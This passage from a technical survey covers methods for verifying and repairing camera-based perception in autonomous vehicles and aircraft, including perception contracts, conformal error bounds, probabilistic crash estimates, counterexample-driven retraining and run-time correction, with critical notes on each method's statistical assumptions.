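An estimate is harmful if acting on it makes the tracking error grow from one step to the next. The tracking error is the size of the steering angle the controller would compute from exact estimates, ignoring the steering limit. The radius excludes all harmful estimates, so correctness holds by construction. Hsieh and colleagues also inserted the sets into C code for the controller and the vehicle, and checked the code with CBMC, a verification tool for C programs. This matters because code can differ from the mathematics, for example in how it computes an arctangent when the divisor is zero.

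They measured conformance on a separate set of test images, using grids of 8 × 5, 8 × 10 and 8 × 20 cells, each with eight intervals of deviation. In several cells of the finest grid, more than 90% of the estimates fell inside the sets. Smaller cells helped because a straight line fits a narrow range better, and because the radius has to be chosen for the worst state in the cell. Conformance also improved when the test images showed only two-lane roads.

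Near the lane centre, agreement was poor. The reduced problem shows why if we replace its requirement with a rule that the deviation must not grow:

| True deviation (m) | Tolerated error if the car must end within 0.3 m (m) | Tolerated error if the deviation must not grow (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Each figure is the largest error that is safe in both directions. A car exactly on the centre line can only move away from it, so under the second rule any error there is harmful. A cell that touches the centre line therefore gets a radius of zero, however accurate the module is.

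In the LaneNet study, the tracking error is also zero when a car left of the centre points to the right at a particular angle, so the cells with poor agreement formed a diagonal band. The band moved to the centre line when the researchers measured the tracking error by deviation alone, and it shrank to a spot around the point of zero deviation and heading when they used the combined size of the two. The poor agreement therefore comes from the requirement rather than from LaneNet.

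Hsieh and colleagues consider the gap unimportant around that point, because the car is centred and pointing straight. They are probably right about the car, but the proof does not cover the states in which a well-controlled car spends most of its time. One remedy would be to let the tracking error grow as long as it stays below a small limit. The researchers also warn against treating the share of matching estimates as a probability of safe driving, since they drew the test images uniformly from the states and conditions.

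### Narrowing the conditions until a proof works

Li and colleagues reverse the order by first fitting the sets to the module and then checking whether they are safe. If the sets are unsafe, their algorithm, DaRePC, narrows the range of conditions in which the system may operate.

M(x) is again a ball whose centre comes from regression. Its radius comes from quantile regression, which fits a curve so that a chosen share of the data lies below it. For a share of 91%, each unit the curve is below a data point adds 0.91 to the loss, and each unit it is above one adds 0.09. The curve with the lowest total loss therefore lies above about 91% of the recorded errors.

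To choose the number of samples, Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. Let p̂ be the share of n random samples that fall inside the contract, and p_c the true share. With probability at least 1 − δ,

p_c ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For a gap of one percentage point and δ = 0.1%, n must be about 34,500. A contract that covers 91% of those samples should then cover at least 90% of all estimates from the same distribution.

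A reachability program next computes, for each moment, a set that contains every state the system could reach if it received any estimates in the contract. There are three possible outcomes:

- The set stays within the safety limits throughout. The contract is correct, and the algorithm returns it with the permitted conditions.
- At some moment, the set lies entirely outside the limits. The algorithm returns the initial states and conditions as a counterexample.
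- The set lies partly outside. The algorithm splits the initial states into smaller groups, removes conditions in which the estimates were far from the truth, fits a new contract and tries again.

The main test simulated an aircraft landing by camera from 2.3 km away. A neural network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The conditions were the angle of the sun and the brightness of the ambient light, which ranged from 0.2 to 1.2, with 1.0 as normal.

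After 12 rounds of refinement, DaRePC found a contract that covered 92.4% of the samples and kept all modelled landings within the limits. DaRePC had mostly removed conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15, but it had also removed a patch of nearly normal brightness where glare from the sun hid the key points. Some dim conditions remained because the sun made up for the weak ambient light.

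Li and colleagues simulated landings with the real perception code. All 30 landings in the permitted conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 in the removed conditions violated the limits. For a second set of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 landings simulated from it were unsafe. They also tested a drone that flies through gates in a simulated laboratory. They required only 70% conformance for the drone because its perception was so sensitive. All 20 flights in the permitted conditions were safe, compared with 1 of 20 outside them.

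The safe landings are encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee them because it requires every estimate to lie in the contract. Each landing produced about 1,000 estimates, so at 90% conformance about 100 would fall outside the contract, and the proof does not limit the harm they could do. In the 30 test landings, 98.6% of the estimates fell inside the contract. One landing left the computed set of reachable states but stayed within the safety limits. Thirty safe landings alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

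*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from staying within limits to converging on the desired motion. Its contracts require a measure of the distance from that motion to keep falling for every estimate in M(x).

### Fitting and testing on the same samples

The 90% figure is also not fully justified, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to a contract fixed before the samples are drawn. DaRePC chooses the radius so that about 91% of the samples fall inside, then applies the inequality to those same samples, so the share p̂ is a result of the fit and not an independent test.

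In an extreme case, a completely flexible fitting program could put a tiny set around each recorded estimate and leave M(x) empty for every other state. It would cover 100% of the samples and almost none of the module's future estimates. A simple regression curve cannot do this, and with 40,000 samples the overestimate of coverage is probably small, but the inequality as stated does not bound it.

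One fix is to use enough samples to account for the program's choice of contract. If it picked from a million candidates listed in advance, the same gap and δ would require about 104,000 samples. It is easier to fit the contract on one set of samples and count how often it holds on another. The 30 test landings come close to such a check, but their 30,000 estimates are not independent, because neighbouring images in a landing are similar.

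Repeated attempts weaken this result too. Twelve rounds produce up to 13 contracts, so even with new test samples in every round, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could reach 1.3%, compared with 0.1% for a single contract.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result holds only if the states and conditions encountered in use follow the sampling distribution. The aircraft also needs a way to check whether the current light is in the permitted range.

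### Synthesising the contract

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) uses counterexample-guided synthesis to find a contract instead of a controller. The method starts with a controller that is provably safe under perfect perception and a set of images with known true states. The contract is a logical formula about pairs of true values and estimates. It must hold for every pair from the images, and every pair that satisfies it must lead to a safe action.

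A learner proposes a decision tree, which tests one inequality after another. A verifier then returns pairs that the tree includes but that lead to unsafe actions.

Suppose we have a few images with small errors for the reduced lane-keeping problem with p = 0.5. The learner might first propose a contract that allows any error up to 0.5 m. The verifier could return the counterexample d = 0.4 and d̂ = −0.1, which leaves the car 0.45 m off centre. The learner might then split the states, allowing errors up to 0.4 m when the car is within 0.2 m of the centre and up to 0.2 m elsewhere, and this contract passes verification.

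Astorga and colleagues assume that all estimates from the supplied images lead to safe actions. If an estimate leads to an unsafe action, no correct contract can include it, and the engineer has to exclude that part of the state space or change the system. The 2021 method starts from these estimates.

The researchers tested the method on LaneNet and on a farm robot that drives between rows of crops, and report that the contracts also fitted estimates from later runs well. They recommend checking estimates against the contract during test drives, which is stricter than checking whether the car stays in its lane. An estimate that does no harm on a dry road at low speed still violates the contract if it would be dangerous on a wet road or at a higher speed. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) reverses the map, giving the possible error for each estimate so that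 the controller can allow for it.

### Error bounds that hold for whole runs

A bound that covers 90% or even 99% of single estimates can still fail at least once in most runs with hundreds of estimates. The state-dependent bounds of Waite and colleagues hold for a whole run at once, with a probability that the user chooses. They use conformal prediction, which here ranks recorded runs by their largest error. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the N recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the tenth-largest recorded value is at most 10/(N + 1).

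Waite and colleagues divide the state space into regions. For each region, they take the largest error from each recorded run and rank these values. For 95% confidence with seven regions, each region's error bound may fail with a probability of at most 5%/7, or about 0.7%. With 1,500 runs, that bound is the tenth-largest value. The seven probabilities add up to at most 5%, so all the bounds hold throughout a new run with a probability of at least 95%. A reachability program then computes where the system can go if the bounds hold.

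They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. A neural network estimated the car's position from blurred images, and the controller received the exact speed. They used 500 runs to choose the regions and another 1,500 to set the bounds, so that they did not fit and test on the same data. The largest reachable set over 90 steps had a size of 0.939 with one bound for the whole state space, 0.225 with bounds that varied over time, and 0.115 with seven optimised regions. The smaller sets took longer to compute. The average time was about 87 minutes with the seven regions and 18 minutes with the single bound.

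The 95% applies to runs with the same controller and distribution of starting positions and image noise as the recorded runs. In the 2021 loop, a designer would therefore have to compute the bounds from new random runs with the final p. Waite and colleagues leave computing bounds from runs with a different controller to future work.

### Estimating the probability of a crash

The braking model of Cleaveland and colleagues gives a range for the probability of a safe stop. They use two steps to widen the observed detection rate in each distance interval.

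The first step is to compute a confidence interval for the detection rate. With 90 detections in 100 images, for instance, the 95% interval runs from about 82% to 95%. This interval is for the average rate over that stretch of road, but the rate may be higher at the near end than at the far end. The second step therefore uses logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to all the data, to estimate how much the rate changes within the stretch. The researchers widen the interval by that amount on both sides. A model checker, a program that calculates probabilities for such models, then finds the lowest and highest chance of a safe stop.

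The true probability lies in this range with a confidence that the user sets, provided that the curve does not understate the change within any interval. In the CARLA driving simulator, the researchers collected images from 500 approaches, at a constant 6 m/s, to a parked car. They then ran the braking system 500 times, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s, and the vehicle crashed in 330 of those runs.

Because the widened range contained the measured probability, the test shows that the method can recognise a bad braking system. The model assumes that detection rates measured during slow approaches also hold at 20 m/s. The confidence intervals treat the 181,000 detector outputs as independent, although they came from only 500 approaches, about 360 from each.

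In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) build a separate model for each environmental condition. For every true state, they count how often the network gives each possible answer on a set of test images, and use these frequencies as probabilities. Their main example is TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system, which estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. In dark images where the aircraft was centred and pointing straight, the network gave one wrong heading more often (621 times) than the right one (499 times).

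They calculated the chance of straying too far from the centre line during two periods of 20 time steps, for an aircraft that is centred and aligned at the start with a probability of at least 90%:

| Light in the two periods | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One model for all images | 30.7% |

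The single model mixes the bright and dark images, as if the light could change at random at every step. It doesn't show that the system works fairly well in bright light but fails more than half the time in the dark. A surrogate that leaves out the colour of the broken-down car has a similar weakness.

If the order of the conditions is unknown in advance, another rule gives a looser bound. Suppose each period has a failure probability of at most ε from any permitted distribution of starting states, and a period without failure always ends in a permitted distribution. Then the probability of at least one failure in k periods, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For ε = 3% and k = 10, this bound is about 26%.

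These probabilities are exact for the model, in which the network's output at each step depends only on the current state and the light. But Watson and colleagues use the observed frequencies without the allowance for sampling error that Cleaveland and colleagues found necessary.

### Adding assumptions and proofs to tests

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines evidence from simulation tests, proofs checked in Lean, and assumptions the user states explicitly. The user describes the environment in Scenic. Contracts specify what each component guarantees under given conditions, and the tool calculates what they imply for the whole system.

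In their braking example, a radar, a laser and a camera each measure the distance to the car ahead, and the system uses the median. They assume the manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, the radar and laser readings are close to the true distance. The median is one of these two readings or lies between them, so it is also close, whatever the camera reports. This argument covers 35% of the scenes, so the tool simulates only scenes from the other 65%.

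After eight hours, the tool established with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of scenes from the Scenic program. Testing the same system without the sensor guarantees gave a bound of 91.55%. In a second example, a drone had to fly along a wall in wind. The bound was 99.81% with the guarantees and 99.61% without them, both at 99.9% confidence. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes, whereas the car's proofs had taken a lot of manual work.

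These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Vin and colleagues assume that full braking slows the car as specified in at least 99% of cases, so testing cannot raise the result for the car above 99%. They also report that 15 minutes of testing with the sensor guarantees gave a better bound than eight hours without them. Skipping 35% of the scenes lets the tool cover only about one and a half times as many in the same period, which is far too few to explain the improvement. One possible explanation is that the simulated sensors sometimes fail in conditions where the argument assumes they do not, in which case part of the improvement comes from leaving those failures out.

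The braking example has no learned perception module either. All three sensors report the true distance plus an artificial error, and the camera's error is a little random noise. The results show how to use a testing budget well, but not how safe a car that uses a neural network for perception would be.

Among the models in the following table, only the surrogate of Ghosh and colleagues serves to choose a new controller.

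| Model | Source of the model | What the coverage or guarantee applies to | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Estimates in counterexamples | Recorded steps only | No counterexample in the last search |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Safety requirement, centred by regression | Single estimates, uniform over states and conditions | Over 90% inside the sets in several cells, few near the lane centre |
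| Li and colleagues | Quantile regression in a shrinking range of conditions | Single estimates from the sampling distribution | 92.4% of the fitted samples inside |
| Astorga and colleagues | Images with known true states, and a verifier | The supplied images | A contract that is correct by proof, without a probability |
| Waite and colleagues | Largest errors in recorded runs | Whole runs with the same controller and starting distribution | All error bounds hold in at least 95% of runs |
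| Cleaveland and colleagues | Detection rates by distance | Probability of a safe stop, if rates depend only on distance | Range contained the measured probability |
| Watson and colleagues | Error frequencies for each condition | The probabilistic model itself | 3.0% failures in bright light, 55.1% in the dark |
| Vin and colleagues | Tests, proofs and assumptions | Scenes from a Scenic program | At least 94.59% safe, with 99.8% confidence |

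## Retraining or correcting perception instead of the controller

When the perception module places the cones 15 m too close, the car brakes too early. Ghosh and colleagues address this by changing the controller and leaving the module as it is. An engineer could instead retrain the module on images like the ones it misread, or keep both unchanged and add software that adjusts the estimate or takes over while the car is driving.

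### Retraining on misread images

Before helping develop the 2021 method, Ghosh and Seshia worked on retraining. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a loop for retraining squeezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around cars. A program picks a scene by setting 14 quantities, such as the background, the positions of the cars and the brightness. It assembles the picture from a library of 35 roads and 36 cars and runs the network on it. If precision (the share of the network's boxes that match a car) or recall (the share of cars that get a matching box) is below 75%, the program adds the picture to the training set. Nobody has to label the picture, because the program placed the cars.

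The paper calls such a picture a counterexample, but it is only a failed component test, since no car drives on the network's output.

The network started with 1,500 training pictures and scored above 98% on both measures on ordinary test pictures. Its precision was between 37% and 74% on test sets of difficult pictures. Adding 750 misread pictures to the training set raised this precision by 14 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the search method. Cropping, flipping and blurring existing pictures, a common way to enlarge a training set, raised it by 5 points. The experiment had no control that added 750 new pictures chosen without regard to errors, so some of the gain may come from the new scenes.

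Dreossi and colleagues also looked for features that the misread pictures shared, such as white cars seen from behind on forest roads, and used those features to direct the search. 250 pictures found this way worked about as well as 750 from random sampling.

Images that the network misread became harder to find as it improved. The first three rounds took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and the researchers stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They treat the growing search time as an informal measure of assurance. In the third round, precision on the newest failures rose from 53% to 88%, but precision on failures from the first round fell from 86% to 84%. The VerifAI toolkit, which Dreossi and colleagues presented the following year, includes the same retraining scheme.

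### Weighting errors by their consequences

The 2018 loop treats all misread pictures alike, including those that would do no harm on the road. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) keeps the controller fixed and trains the perception module to avoid errors that are risky with that controller. Its risk function ρ(s, ε) gives the expected future cost if the module makes error ε in state s and its later errors follow an assumed distribution. A cautious designer can average the cost over only the worst outcomes.

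They use the function in two ways. One is to add it to the training loss, so that the network learns to err in the less dangerous direction:

risk-sensitive loss = ordinary loss + λ·ρ(s, ŝ − s)

Here ŝ is the estimated state and λ sets the importance of risk. The other is to collect more training images in states where an error could do the most damage, using the weight

w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

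In the braking example, for a car travelling at 7.6 m/s that has not started to brake, the weight is largest when the cones are slightly more than 11.6 m away, the shortest distance in which the car can stop. The weight is small at 5 m, because the car hits the cones even with a perfect estimate, and at 60 m, because the network has plenty of time to detect them later.

In a small test, a camera-guided pendulum had to stay upright for 500 time steps. It lasted 152 steps on average with 50 training images from uniformly chosen states, and all 500 in every trial when the 50 images were chosen by weight. The main test simulated an aircraft that has to detect other aircraft by camera and climb or descend to avoid them. In 1,000 encounters that would all end in a near collision without evasive action, choosing the training images by weight reduced near collisions by 33%. Adding the risk term to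 the loss brought the reduction to 37%, while the risk term alone helped only slightly.

Corso and colleagues count only missed aircraft as risky, because in their model a false alarm makes a flight less efficient but does not cause a collision. In automatic braking, the same choice could lead to more crashes, because it would train the network to report cones whenever it is uncertain, and needless braking caused the rear-end crashes in the 2021 experiment. The measure of risk would therefore also have to include collisions with the car behind.

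### Retraining in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work retrains models that turn camera images into a planned path without a separate perception estimate that an engineer could inspect. *CorrectAD* (2025) analyses a model's failures, generates driving video that resembles them and trains the model on old and new footage. *SPHINX* (2026) diagnoses a model's weaknesses, builds new scenarios from them, retrains the model and diagnoses it again. *RefineDrive* (2026) trains a model on collisions and road departures from that model's own simulated driving.

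In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report detailed results for a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. They inserted the pedestrian and the vehicle into scenes reconstructed from real drives. After each round of training, they measured how often the model failed at each level of difficulty and generated more scenarios at the levels where it failed most. Five rounds used 2,100 scenarios, each paired with a matching one that has no pedestrian.

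Retraining raised the share of test scenarios without a predicted collision from 26% to 58% for the model AutoVLA and from 39% to 77% for ReCogDrive. The matching scenarios were essential for preventing needless braking, which stayed at or below 1.3% when they were included in training. Without them, the model reached a collision-free rate of 94%, but only by braking indiscriminately. On a full-size vehicle, ReCogDrive passed safely in 4 of 5 runs after retraining, compared with 1 of 5 before. Chance alone would produce an improvement at least this large about one time in ten.

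Luo and colleagues froze the vision encoder, which first processes the image, in both models and retrained only later parts, so these gains did not come from better image processing. Both models learned to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle, but their braking once the pedestrian appeared remained limited. In this respect, the result is closer to changing the controller than to correcting perception.

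### Does changing the controller take less data?

Ghosh and colleagues say their approach needs far less data than improving perception. This seems to fit the totals of 11 traces for lane keeping and 40 counterexamples for braking, compared with 750 misread pictures for squeezeDet.

But a trace contains many images. If the lane-keeping car processed ten images a second for four seconds, 11 traces would contain about 440, more than the 250 that were enough in the directed search. The pendulum needed only 50. These figures exclude the simulations and images that revealed no failure, which may account for most of the computing time.

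It is plausible but untested that choosing two numbers, p1 and p2, takes less data than adjusting all the weights of a neural network. However, the new p1 and p2 suit only one controller for one task, while a network that no longer confuses orange cars with cones could help any controller that uses it. A fair test would start both repairs from the same module and failures, allow both the same number of simulations, and count the remaining failures in new random runs.

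### Working back from the estimate

During a drive, the car has only the estimate, so a correction at run time has to begin by working out which true states could have produced it. For a perception contract M and an estimate y, the answer is

M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y is in M(x)

If the module's estimates always obey the contract, this set always contains the true state.

Miao and colleagues learn the set from data instead of inverting a contract. They drove a simulated car for three hours in 20 kinds of weather, recorded 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states, and trained a Bayesian neural network on most of them. Each weight in such a network has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. Running the network several times on the same estimate, with newly drawn weights each time, produces a range of candidate states. The correction then has three steps:

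1. Discard candidates outside R, a set of states that the car never has to leave if its perception is perfect.
2. Choose the riskiest remaining candidate. Risk rises as the car gets closer to the vehicle ahead or the lane boundary, or turns away from the direction of the lane.
3. Give the unchanged controller the values that perfect perception would report for that state.

If the candidates place the vehicle ahead at 22, 27 and 31 m and otherwise agree, the controller acts as if that vehicle were 22 m away.

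The researchers tested the correction on cruise control with lane keeping. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but with the real perception module, the car left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in all 45 scenarios with rain or fog and in no others. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe.

Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to true states outside the candidate set, which contained the true state 91.2% of the time on test data. Such misses cannot fully explain the failures, because the recovered runs probably contained them too. At that rate, the set would contain the true state for all of 50 independent estimates only about 1% of the time. Some steering controllers evidently tolerate a miss better than others, since nine of the failures occurred with one controller, three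 with another and none with the third, although all three faced the same roads and weather.

In the 33 recovered scenarios, the car took 2.8% longer on average than it did with perfect perception. The reported delays were also small in clear weather, averaging 2.6%, although the car was safe there without any correction.

### When the riskiest state is the wrong choice

The safety proof assumes that if state A is at least as risky as state B, any action that keeps the car in R from A also keeps it in R from B. The action chosen for the riskiest candidate is then also safe for the true state, provided the true state is among the candidates.

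This fails when a car follows closely behind. Suppose the car is travelling at 7.6 m/s, and the cones are 16 m away in one candidate and 50 m away in the other. The controller acts on the nearer candidate and brakes at 1.8 m/s². If the cones are really 50 m away, a driver 10 m behind has no reason to brake for them yet. If that driver continues at 7.6 m/s, they hit the car after 3.3 seconds. Acting on the farther candidate instead would be dangerous if the cones were 16 m away. Adding the following car to the state would not remove this conflict.

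*Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021) uses an earlier version of the assumption for a car braking for a stationary obstacle. The assumption is reasonable there because the car only has to avoid that obstacle. The cruise-control experiment also has no vehicle behind the car.

The assumption can also fail in lane keeping. Miao and colleagues use the distance from the lane centre as an example of a risk function. Steering hard to the right keeps a car at the left edge in its lane, but it can push a car near the right edge out, even if that car is slightly closer to the centre. The rule is much safer when all the candidates lie on the same side of the centre.

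### Learned error sets and run-time monitors

A controller can also use the whole set of likely true values. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* describes a neural network that returns this set as an ellipsoid. The training loss penalises true values that fall outside the ellipsoid. It also penalises the ellipsoid's size, because an enormous ellipsoid would contain every possible value and be useless. The researchers tested the network on a real quadcopter that uses a camera to estimate the position of a landing pad. The ellipsoid did not contain the true position in less than 0.2% of the test data. The quadcopter landed safely with a controller that used the ellipsoid, but not with one that ignored it.

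A run-time monitor only raises an alarm, so another program or a person has to respond. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a pretrained network to turn each camera image into a vector, then measures its distance from the vectors of reference images. An engineer can write a temporal-logic condition such as "always stay within 0.409 of these images". If four successive images are at distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, the monitor raises an alarm at the fourth. The method needs no estimate of position or speed, but the experiments include robot manipulation and not road driving.

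Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, used the same kind of failure data for both retraining and monitoring. For TaxiNet, the camera-based system for taxiing aircraft, they estimated which starting states lead off the runway within ten seconds. Retraining the network on images from such states reduced the number of these states by 20%, although the network did worse from some states at another airport. When they instead left the network unchanged and slowed the aircraft whenever a monitor detected a dangerous image, the number fell by 42%.

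The comparison gives the monitor an advantage because its training images came from three runways, while the additional images for retraining came from one, and the researchers retrained only once. A slower aircraft may also fail to reach the edge within ten seconds. The monitor also raises false alarms. At one airport missing from its training data, it caught 99.9% of the dangerous images but classified only about 71% of all images correctly.

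Chakraborty and colleagues also tried to predict failures from disagreement among five networks, but from some starting states the networks agreed on a wrong answer. This is a problem for safety margins based on such disagreement, like those of Yun and Azizan.

### When the estimate lacks the information

Suppose the module reports 15 m both when the cones are 15 m away next to a blue car and when they are 30 m away next to an orange car. No choice of p1 and p2 can distinguish the two cases, and neither can a correction that uses only the estimate. Retraining could help because the two images differ.

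Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, prove a limit that holds for every controller. For a single decision, let q be the best success rate without any sensor, and I the information that the sensor provides about the true state. A higher success rate p is possible only if

p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

Suppose an obstacle is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the car has to pass on the free side. Without a sensor, it succeeds half the time. If the perception system's estimate provides 0.1 bits of information about the side, no controller can succeed more than about 68% of the time. Retraining perception can raise this limit if the image contains more information about the side than the estimate does, but not if fog or glare has hidden the obstacle.

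| Failure | New controller parameters | Retraining | Run-time measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lane-keeping car swings from side to side because errors in d̂ change sign | Help, by adding damping | Helps if it makes the errors smaller | Possible, but changing p1 is simpler |
| The cones seem too close next to an orange car | Help partly, by lowering p1 | Helps, with images of orange cars | Need the image as well as the estimate |
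| d̂ is always 0.3 m too far to the left | Do not help | Helps | Help, by subtracting the known error |
| Glare hides the cones | Hardly help, since the car slows only after detecting them | Does not help if the image does not show them | A monitor can slow the car, but locating the cones takes another sensor |

Engineers therefore need to diagnose a failure before choosing a repair. *DriveFoundry* (2026) makes this a regular step for a driving model that generates several actions and ranks them. If the right action is missing, the developers add training examples of it. If the model ranks the actions wrongly, they review how it evaluates consequences. If it generates an impossible action, they check its information about the scene.

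The choice also depends on access to the perception network. Retraining requires its weights and preferably its original training data, to limit forgetting, and a carmaker that buys its perception module may have neither. Changing p1 and p2 requires only the ability to run the module. If the carmaker gets a retrained module, the old counterexamples still contain the previous module's estimates, so engineers have to rerun those scenes with the new module before fitting another surrogate.
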